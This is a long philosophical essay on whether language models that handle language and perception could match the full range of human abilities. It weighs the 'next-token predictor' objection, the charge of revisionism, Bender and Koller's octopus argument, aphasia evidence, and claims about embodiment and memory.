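# Whether machines that handle language and perception could match the full range of human abilities, and what a simple mechanism shows about them

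## The question and the ideas it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time, and many of the strongest also take in images and sound. Philosophers, engineers and journalists disagree about whether such machines could come to do everything people can do, and about whether the way the machines work settles the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. People often confuse the two, but someone can believe that a machine will match people at every task and still deny that it thinks. The dispute over language models is mostly about ability, though people often bring in arguments about thought.

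In a typical exchange from 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described using Claude, a model from Anthropic, to change the code of a video game. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message, and identified and fixed the fault while she worked. Her article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, contrasted this with a June 2025 article by Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic. Harper had written that such systems work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper wrote that, for almost any computer task, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to consider what a very smart and very motivated human would do. A reader commented on her article that Harper was correct because all language models, at every stage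 of production, predict the next word or word-piece, and later training only shifts the predictions.

### Two claims

Piper says only that readers should stop dismissing what the machines already do. A stronger version of her position, the sufficiency claim, is that a machine that handles language and perception well enough could, with modest additions, match the full range of human abilities.

The reader's reply is a different sort of claim, about how the machine works. It counts against Claude's likeness to people only if people do something other than predict, and the reader offers no evidence about people. This missing evidence is the basis of the revisionism charge, the objection that people who see a machine do a task by simple means decide, without independent evidence, that humans must do it some other way. A related idea is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a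 sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The charge is not new. *Against LLM Reductionism* recalls a machine-learning researcher who told the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander held back the reply that the researcher's mother was one too, though he thought it would have been true.

Neither claim entails the other. The sufficiency claim is about what a machine could do, and the revisionism charge is about what anyone has shown about people. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, retell the case of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, since nicknamed Blockhead. A large team writes the best answer to every question a judge might ask, and the machine looks the answers up. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead would be intelligent, but it would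 converse as well as an adult while working nothing like one. The opposite case is a six-year-old, whose brain presumably works in the same general way as an adult's but who cannot do most of what adults do.

So a critic could prove that Claude works quite unlike a person without refuting the sufficiency claim. Claude might also lack something that people have even if a critic failed to show any difference. Even a visible difference in behaviour need not mean that Claude is less capable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that machines as smart as people might be unable to mimic them well enough to pass for human.

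The revisionism charge is also limited in that it provides no evidence that people work the same way as machines. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My argument against AGI*, holds that a network's success at a human task tells us nothing about the human competence behind that task. People might produce sentences using a grammar in the head, even though statistical programs now beat programs that parse. Someone who makes the revisionism charge can accept this, because they are only asking for evidence that people work differently.

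### How developers make a model

A model starts out as an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) in a fixed arrangement that takes in text and outputs a prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The splits depend more on frequency than on meaning. GPT-3, for example, treated 940 as one token but split 941 into two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think such splits largely explain why language models could struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

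The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thought of as a rough record of what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment; if "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal's features. Engineers introduced this design, the Transformer, in 2017. Earlier networks read text in order and compressed what they had read into one fixed-size summary, so by the end of a novel they had lost much of its beginning. A Transformer processes a whole stretch of text at once, which also makes it much faster to train on large collections of text.

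Take the words "The cat is on the". The last layer gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "moon" a probability of 0.001. During training, the correct answer is the next word of the text. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word, so it is about 0.7 if the text continues with "mat" and about 6.9 if it continues with "moon". The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The program repeats this step billions of times over books, websites, academic articles and computer code. To write new text with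 the trained network, software picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

This is called next-token prediction, and the resulting model is called a base model. Piper installed one, GPT-2, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence instead of answering the question, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history.

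Developers turn a base model into something like Claude or ChatGPT through several rounds of further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples formatted as a request followed by a fitting response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also train "reasoning" models to produce a long series of intermediate tokens before they reply, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves results on logic problems.

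Piper and her reader are each partly right. As the reader insists, every such model still emits one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect what has earned a high score rather than how some existing text is likely to continue, so "predict" is a strained word for what the model does. Piper and the reader also disagree about where the ability comes from. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to the later training, while her reader says that nearly all the information is in the base model. The reader has a fair case here. GPT-2 was a weak predictor, as Piper admits, and Millière and Buckner report that larger models trained on next-token prediction excel at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of English and French sentences. Feedback training particularly improves the ability to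 follow an instruction without examples.

A multimodal model takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text by converting them all into tokens. An image might become a sequence of small patches, each with its own vector, which the layers process alongside the vectors for words. Claude relied on this sort of conversion to read Piper's screenshot. Some products that handle pictures combine more than one program instead. GPT-4 could describe a photograph itself, but to create a picture it wrote a text prompt for a separate program, DALL-E 3.

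### What "how it works" can mean

Piper and her reader both appeal to how the machine works, which can mean several things. These are usually separated using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of description. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models.

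One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the items. This description leaves open whether the register adds in decimal digits, carrying from column to column, or in binary. Either procedure could run on brass wheels or transistors.

For a trained model, "the mechanism" may mean the objective, the learned procedure or the hardware. The same division applies to a brain, though it fits less well.

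| | A language model | A human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the next token; later, earn a high score | For evolution, survival and reproduction; for learning, on one theory, predict the next sensory input |
| Learned procedure | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown |
| Hardware | Logic gates on computer chips | Neurons and the synapses between them |

The model's objective and hardware can each be described in one line because people chose them. People also wrote the program that runs on the chips, and Keller and Eisenmann describe this program as a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. But knowing the multiplications is not enough to work out what a particular model does with a particular question, because networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function, depending on their parameters, and training determined those parameters.

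Suppose a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It might have stored that whole association, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The training objective penalises neither, and both would run on the same chips. Researchers traced the activity inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the two-step route. Such findings so far cover a narrow selection of prompts. Another team had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual units inside GPT-2 respond to. The explanations fitted well for more than a thousand units but failed for the vast majority.

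Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models to the brain, in reply to the commenters who objected to Piper. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly guessing the next sensory input and correcting itself when the guess is wrong. Yet a person working through a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction or sensory input. On this view, calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what it now does.

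Predictive coding is a theory, and the post calls it a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. The main point does not depend on it, since Keller and Eisenmann make a similar argument from evolution alone. They argue that "stay alive" and "reproduce" are about as simple as objectives get, and that these led to territories and friendships. The table also leaves out some differences. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that a child develops through far more sophisticated processes than any that developers use on a network, and with only a tiny fraction of the data. The brain is also harder to inspect. Researchers with access to a network can read the activity of every unit, whereas the smallest element of a typical brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Anyone who says that a machine and a person do a task differently is therefore comparing two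 procedures that nobody can fully describe, and the human one is less well understood.

### Human-level, compared with whom

General capability is, loosely, the ability to do the full range of tasks people can do, at a human level. A machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though authors define the term differently. A usable definition has to specify which people set the standard and whether physical tasks count, since a program that drafts contracts may have no means of changing a tyre.

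Comparisons from the time of GPT-4 used different standards of human ability. Millière and Buckner collect reports that compare language models with the average undergraduate (on essays), with people who sit graduate admissions tests (where GPT-4 ranked between the 80th and 99th percentiles) and with the average software engineer. Keller and Eisenmann cite a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many "false belief" tasks as six-year-old children did. These tasks are stories that test whether someone can follow what a character wrongly believes. No single person has the full range of human abilities. It is spread across a population of people who are each good at a few things, so a machine could match the average adult at everything and still be worse than the specialists in every field.

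A machine could also beat specialists at some tasks and lose to the average adult at others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Claude, which he said often "outpaced" him (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day two organisations that support Lean, the language in which computers checked the proof, declared "full confidence" in it (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Within days Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan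 a wedding.

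## Why language and perception might be enough for everything else

If a model can be strong at mathematics and coding and still struggle to plan a wedding, it may seem odd to expect skill at language and perception to bring every other skill along. The sufficiency claim does expect roughly that. The case for it has four premises:

1. Language reaches into every field of thought, so a machine that fully masters language has mastered the rest too.
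2. Predicting text well enough requires a model of what the text is about, so training on prediction can produce this mastery.
3. Perception and thought share machinery, so matching human perception is progress towards matching human thought.
4. Whatever remains, such as action, memory and motivation, will yield to the same methods.

Someone could accept the argument from language (premises 1 and 2) but reject the argument from perception (premise 3), or vice versa. Both arguments need premise 4, because a machine could talk and see perfectly and still be unable to remember what happened last week.

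### Conversation as a test of everything

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing liked typed conversation because it left out the body. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for losing beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still bring in almost any field of human activity by asking about it. In Turing's specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, takes thirty seconds to give a sum that is wrong by a hundred, and finds checkmate.

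Turing was arguing for a test, and premise 1 reverses his argument by inferring abilities from success on that test. If an interrogator can ask about anything, then a machine that no interrogator could ever tell from a human must be able to do sums, play chess and write verse. Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine is not a counterexample, because the sufficiency claim is about ability and the machine really would get the sums right.

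Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would amount to solving the whole problem of building a human-level machine, and many suspect that understanding language is such a problem. The term imitates a branch of computer science in which theorists show that one problem reduces to another by giving a procedure that turns any solution of the second into a solution of the first. Nobody has given such a procedure for language, for example by showing how to turn a machine with perfect command of language into one that proves theorems. The usual reasoning is looser. It holds that language and general intelligence are probably the same problem because both are very hard and nobody knows how to do either. But people can be badly wrong about what is hard. Translation programs became very good by exploiting huge collections of translated text, without becoming general reasoners.

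The obvious way to reduce other abilities to language and perception is to teach the machine in words, as one teaches a child. Turing had something like this in mind. He noticed that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child would need a great many of them to learn a poem. A teacher who can give instructions in a language needs far fewer. This makes premise 1 more plausible for anything that people learn by being told. It supports the premise less for skills like playing the violin, because someone can understand every sentence of a violin manual and still play badly.

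The argument depends on what "mastering language" means. If it means being able to say whatever a competent adult could say on any subject, premise 1 is close to trivial, because the machine would need most of what a competent adult has. But then mastering language is no easier than the original problem, so it isn't a shortcut. If it means command of words and grammar, it would be a shortcut, but whether the other abilities come with it is an empirical question, and the human brain is the only place to look for evidence.

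### People who lose language and keep thinking

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts two views of what language does. On the cognitive view, people think at least partly in language. On the communicative view, language only conveys existing thoughts from one person to another. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) defend the communicative view with evidence from neuroscience in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They start with a set of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to language whether people hear it, read it or see it signed. These areas respond to both word meanings and sentence structure, so if people think in language, the areas should be active when people think.

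The brain mostly does not use its language network for other kinds of thinking. In brain scans, the network is barely active while people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or work out what someone else believes. Other networks handle these tasks, sometimes in tissue right beside the language areas. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and grasp what another person thinks. Some deaf children who spend years with almost no access to language can also learn mathematics and build causal explanations, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

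Not everyone interprets the patients this way. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on a test in which a large group of patients had to discover the rules for sorting a set of cards. Seventy per cent managed at least two of the six possible sortings. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who have lost much of their understanding of words, managed one or none, while patients whose loss was mainly of grammar often did well. So grammar seems more separable from reasoning than word meaning is. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that damage can spread to neighbouring systems. This might explain why the Wernicke's patients did badly, but it remains a guess unless someone can show what else those patients had lost.

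*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises a different objection, that two systems that are separate in an adult need not have developed separately. A child might use language to build abilities that later run without it. Fedorenko and colleagues partly answer this, since the two systems already look separate in children of about four. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects the communicative view altogether and holds that language creates thoughts, but he argues from linguistic theory and aesthetics rather than evidence from patients.

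If Fedorenko and her co-authors are right, a copy of the human language network alone would produce good sentences and fail at sums. A machine trained on text need not have the same limits, because training penalises wrong predictions of whatever people wrote, and people write with their whole brains. A mathematician, for example, works out a proof using areas outside the language network, then writes it up, and the proof becomes training text. A machine that has to predict the last line of a calculation gets a smaller penalty if it can do the calculation. Fedorenko and colleagues also describe language as a powerful tool for passing on knowledge, and they attribute some of the harm of language deprivation to missing information. Both points favour training on text.

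The people with good language and poor reasoning show that fluency is weak evidence of other abilities, which matters to anyone testing a machine. Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, address this by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning and a grasp of situations and other people. A model shows formal competence when it writes "the keys to the cabinet are" instead of "is", and functional competence when it can suggest where to look for the keys. *Large Language Models* (2023) paraphrases the distinction as being good at language versus being good at thought, and considers it useful however one interprets the brain evidence.

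Mahowald and colleagues found the models of the time surprisingly good at the formal kind and patchy at the functional kind, where they often needed special training or help from other programs. That assessment is now partly out of date. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, credit later models with non-trivial performance on some forms of reasoning, though they still call them fragile. What remains of the 2023 argument is the suggestion that a model using language as people do might need one mechanism for form and another for thought. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether current models already have this division. If they don't, developers may need new designs or training procedures to create it, though nothing in the brain evidence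 rules out ordinary training producing it.

### The octopus

Premise 2 is about what a program can learn by predicting. A program that predicts the next move in written records of chess games will do better if it keeps track of the pieces, even though nobody has shown it a board. Perhaps, then, a program that predicts everything people write will do better if it keeps track of everything they write about.

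Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between an expression and the intent that a speaker uses it to convey. One can think of this relation as a long list of pairs, each with an expression *e* and an intent *i*. To understand someone is to get from the *e* to the *i*. Training on text alone provides the expressions without the intents, and they argue that no number of expressions is enough to work out the pairing.

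They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics and eventually can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. O also notices that some words turn up in similar places and treats them as roughly interchangeable. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

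O handles small talk well because its purpose is mostly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how to improve it. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't kill A first. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

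The story supports two conclusions. The first is that O does not know what the words mean. This is hard to deny by Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, and *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that under such a definition a system that handles only form fails automatically. The second is that O's ignorance must eventually show in what O can do, and only this conclusion threatens the sufficiency claim. Bender and Koller assert it too, and expect any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. People often confuse the two conclusions. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes papers that cite the argument as though it had measured how particular models perform, when it is a claim about what is possible in principle.

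The conclusion about ability depends heavily on how little information O has. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, observes that the argument tacitly treats the octopus as analogous to a large language model. But O has overheard only two people chatting, while a large model trains on trillions of tokens, which presumably include a good deal about bears and sharpened sticks. An octopus trained on that much text might give better advice than B. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the story is also unfair in the opposite direction, because it gives O more than a language model starts with. An octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is. The paper sees no reason to accept, before trying, any limit on what a system can learn from language.

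Claude used an error message to fix Kelsey Piper's video game, so it is well past GPT-2's failure. But this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because their argument concerns systems trained on form alone, and Claude was also trained on human feedback and images.

Other replies question whether text contains only half of each pair. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the thing a word refers to from its sense, roughly the way the word presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in sense. The octopus lacks meaning if meaning is only reference, but if sense is also a kind of meaning, a model's vectors may carry some of it, because how people use a word alongside other words reflects its sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence about reference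 too. It reports that a mathematical mapping can match language models' vectors for words with vision models' vectors for images, so that the text vector for a concept retrieves the right visual one. Bender and Koller had assumed that O could never pick out a coconut from a row of objects. If the mapping holds up, O has most of what the task requires and needs only to learn how the two sets of vectors line up. To learn that, O might need to see a little of the world above the water, but much less than it would see by growing up there.

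There is also direct evidence that a predictor can come to model its subject. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes a study of a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity after each move, and another study found something similar for chess. However, later work suggests that such networks may hold a collection of rules of thumb instead of one unified model. Training pushes a network towards a better model only while the rules of thumb cause errors. The words "well enough" in premise 2 cover a wide range of cases.

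Gupta and Pruthi add that tracking states may fall short of understanding. They borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and the falling patterns test whether 641 has any divisors besides 1 and itself. One stretch of dominoes falls only if the machine finds such a divisor, and it never falls. A program that tracked every domino could report that no neighbouring domino ever hit that stretch, but it would miss the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. This is a good point about simulation, but it weakens premise 2 less than it may seem to, because text about a domino computer would include people's explanations of it, and a program has to predict those as well as the dominoes.

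### What text leaves out

The newest version of the octopus argument swaps the story for a proof. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat language use as a probability distribution over meanings *M*, utterances *U* and contexts *C*. They write H(*M* | *U*) for the uncertainty about what the speaker meant that is left once one has the utterance, and split it in two:

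H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, since people usually understand each other. The second term is what the context tells the listener beyond the words. From this they derive a ceiling on the probability *p* that anyone working from the utterance alone recovers the right meaning out of *n* possible ones:

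*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)] / log₂(*n* − 1)

Here H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. In an example that goes back to Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" If the shout is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab", "put that slab down", "watch out for the slab" or "that's a slab", then H(*M* | *U*) is two bits and the ceiling is one in four, which a larger model or a longer training run can't raise.

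The proof is sound within its scope, but a person who found the word "Slab!" on a slip of paper would face the same limit as a machine. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, although a language model often receives it as text in its prompt. The limit therefore applies where people rely on something that nobody wrote down, such as a pointing finger or the half-built wall in front of them. A camera could capture much of this. So the result counts against the view that text alone is enough, but it is close to an argument for the sufficiency claim, which is about language and perception together. Cheng and Cotterell note that the leading models no longer learn from text alone.

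### From seeing to thinking

The argument from perception took shape around 2016, when neural networks were starting to match people at recognising speech and faces. Face recognition impressed people who had been unimpressed by chess programs, because the brain has an area that specialises in faces and has a long evolutionary history, while humans did not evolve to play chess.

An engineer and a biologist might react to this news differently. The engineer sees a network that recognises dogs as one more tool, like a program that proves theorems. A general intelligence would also need a part that had goals and used the recogniser to pursue them, and that part would probably look nothing like the recogniser. The biologist sees that the brain uses broadly similar cells throughout and evolved in small steps. The frontal lobes, which people associate with planning and will, probably grew out of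 areas that handled sensation in fish. Perception and judgement even go wrong in similar ways. A grey shape looks white against a dark background, and a mediocre option looks good next to worse ones. The biologist concludes that if engineers have worked out how one part of the brain does its job, they may need only a few changes to get the rest.

The biologist's view has a problem, because shared tissue doesn't show shared function. In the scans that Fedorenko and colleagues review, the language network, the network for hard problems and the network for thinking about other minds all consist of cortex, some of it adjacent, but they perform different functions. The biologist can answer that this is one material doing different jobs after different training, which is what premise 3 needs. But then premise 3 means only that engineers may have found a suitable material, and it doesn't follow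 that a network that sees is already partly a network that plans.

It is also unclear whether machines handle language and perception the way people do. A racing car can match a cheetah's speed without explaining how cheetahs run, and image networks of that period could classify random noise as a familiar object with high confidence. Fellous and colleagues point to the brain's massive feedback, in which higher areas send signals back to the earliest stages of sensing, and they regard attention in a Transformer as an inferior version of it.

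Machines now support premise 3 better than brains do, because a multimodal model handles words and images in the same layers. Whatever is true of the cortex, a single design works for both reading and seeing, which the engineer of 2016 had less reason to expect than the biologist did. However, the engineer's example of what would be missing was motivation, which is neither reading nor seeing.

### Bodies, memory and motives

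Any defense of premise 4 has to account for whatever language and perception leave out, and critics usually start with the body. The older form of the objection criticizes Turing directly. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, complain that he put a wall between the interrogator and the machine and that research has stayed behind it ever since. They think a general intelligence has to operate in physical as well as virtual settings, and without words as well as with them.

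Both sides in this dispute cite Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Turing used her example to show that a pupil can get an education through any channel that carries messages both ways, so a machine might do without eyes or legs. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas later used her case to argue that language can make up for missing senses. Efimov and colleagues reply that Keller's teachers relied on her sense of touch. They also recall a Soviet experiment in which four students described as deaf-blind graduated from Moscow State University. All four had learned to speak before losing their sight and hearing, and each kept some sight or hearing, although the official account was that they had been without sight, hearing and speech from birth. No human case can show what language achieves without a body, because every human pupil has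 one.

Fellous and colleagues make the strongest recent version of the objection. They define an embodied system as one that receives input from an environment through sensors, acts on that environment, and has an identity that lasts over time. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, and that it may be what separates the "simulated" general intelligence that language models may already show from "actual" general intelligence. One of their reasons is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak, since those agents all have a metabolism too. Their better reason is that an agent that acts learns what its actions cause, and learns from its successes and failures what matters. They think common sense is more likely to come from predicting the results of one's own actions than from predicting a fixed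 dataset.

People who think language and perception are enough can accept most of this and reply that video, simulation and robots can supply the missing experience. The definition allows this reply, since Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies as bodies, and they also recommend building them. Even Claude acted on an environment and observed the result when it changed a game's code and read a screenshot of the crash, although it lacked the lasting identity that they require.

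Each kind of data has its own gap. Video shows motion but not the consequences of the viewer's own choices. Gupta and Pruthi also caution that a program can generate plausible-looking video without keeping track of the objects in it. A simulator lets an agent act, but it usually leaves out problems a real robot faces, such as heat, delays and limited energy. Developers have also trained models on robot data to turn images and instructions into movements. Fellous and colleagues object that these models work in discrete turns while the world runs continuously, cost a lot to train, and tend to be tied to particular hardware. These are serious engineering complaints, but they do not show that a machine needs a body to reason, and someone whose definition of general capability excludes physical tasks can set most of them aside.

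Memory is harder to set aside. A language model learns during training, but using it afterward doesn't change its parameters. According to Fellous and colleagues, attempts to let models keep learning have tended to damage what they had already learned, whereas people form new memories every day, consolidate them during sleep and lose little of the old ones. Software can store notes and add them to the prompt, much as a person might consult a diary. This works for remembering a colleague's name, but it is a poor way to acquire a skill.

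Motivation looks easier than the engineer of 2016 supposed. A dog that gets a treat for barking has to work out whether it earned the treat by barking, barking on command or standing near its owner. This is a problem of sorting experiences into categories, which networks are good at. Developers already use reward to shape what models do. People can also provide the goals, as Piper did when she asked for a repair. A machine that works only on request may lack something that people have, but it can still do the tasks.

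### Which premises carry the weight

The sufficiency claim depends little on premise 3. A multimodal model could still read the screenshot even if networks turned out to see quite differently from the brain. Premise 1 is hard to dispute if "mastering language" includes everything a competent adult can say, but then it only restates how much a machine would have to learn.

The argument from language therefore rests on premise 2, since prediction has to be what gets the machine there. The Othello result shows that prediction can produce a model of a small world with fixed rules. The brain evidence doesn't count against the same thing happening on a larger scale, and Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling allows it if the machine can also see. Only tests of actual machines can settle how far this goes. Premise 4 has to justify the word "modest". At present it is weakest on learning from experience, where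 the known methods damage what a model has already learned, and on physical work, for those who count it among the abilities to be matched.

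## From a simple mechanism to a difference from people, and the charge of revisionism

Suppose a machine does well on such tests. A critic can still refuse to count the success because of how the machine achieved it, as Kelsey Piper's reader did by insisting that every language model predicts the next token. In full, the critic's argument has four steps:

1. The machine does the task by something simple, such as predicting the next token.
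2. People do not do the task by anything so simple.
3. So the machine does the task differently from people.
4. So the machine's success does not show that it has the human ability.

Step 3 follows from the two premises. Step 4 also assumes that only the human way of doing the task counts, which many people would reject. But the argument usually has a problem before that step, because critics tend to argue for premise 1 and leave premise 2 unstated.

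An article in The American Scholar points out that software has to translate every instruction into machine language, "which offers only operations on groups of bits", before a computer can carry it out. It compares the computer to someone who can read Dante only in English and so cannot claim to understand Italian. But the brain of a fluent Italian reader has only signals passing between cells, and those aren't Italian either. The comparison therefore depends on premise 2, that the reader's brain does something with its signals that no program could do with bits, and no fact about bits can establish that premise.

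*Against LLM Reductionism* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying that language models are "just trying to autocomplete our sentences" and that general intelligence takes more depth than that. His reason was that these systems have no models of the world. This is a better argument than calling them autocomplete, since people clearly do have some model of the world and researchers can check whether a machine has one. But the autocomplete label doesn't support it, because a system that completes sentences may or may not have a model of the world.

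One can also accept premise 1 without meaning it as a criticism. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan holds that when people ask a language model who first walked on the Moon, they are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote him as calling next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models. He goes on to say it is noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

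### What people revise when a machine succeeds

In 1964 Thomas Evans, a student at MIT, finished a program that solved analogy puzzles about geometric shapes. Anyone who had believed that machines could not reason by analogy now had to change their mind about something. They could decide that analogies had never been much of a sign of intelligence, that people must solve such puzzles some other way, or that people were simpler than they had thought.

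Treating a task as less important once a machine can do it is called the AI effect. Evans's teacher, Marvin Minsky, recalled in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that some critics seemed to argue that if a machine could do that kind of reasoning, then maybe it wasn't so important. Another critic complained that the program, which used about 60,000 instructions, was too complicated to support an interesting psychological theory. Minsky was hardly neutral and did not name these critics. Still, the usual complaint is that a machine's method is too simple, so a program of any size might have drawn objections.

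The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with the quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The sceptical article in The American Scholar also describes programs that count as AI when they first appear and become ordinary applications once the novelty wears off.

Sometimes we should stop treating a task as a test of intelligence after a machine has done it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, but could do little else. Many people had expected a machine that could do this to be intelligent in other ways too, so chess turned out to be a poor test of general ability. That conclusion doesn't require a theory of how Kasparov thinks. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, conceded that a program that does just one thing well is not much like an intelligent person. He also saw that critics could keep adding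 demands forever. A critic can say that a chess program doesn't count because it never learned the game. If it did learn, the critic can say that it learned under special conditions and not by talking to people in English. Such demands become suspicious when the critic's only reason for rejecting the last test is that a machine passed it.

The charge of revisionism applies instead to people who leave the test alone but also claim that whatever Kasparov does when he plays, it can't be anything like a search through possible moves. That claim may well be right, but it is about a human being, and nobody can establish it by examining Deep Blue. Psychologists have studied how chess masters think, and the charge doesn't apply to a critic who relies on their findings.

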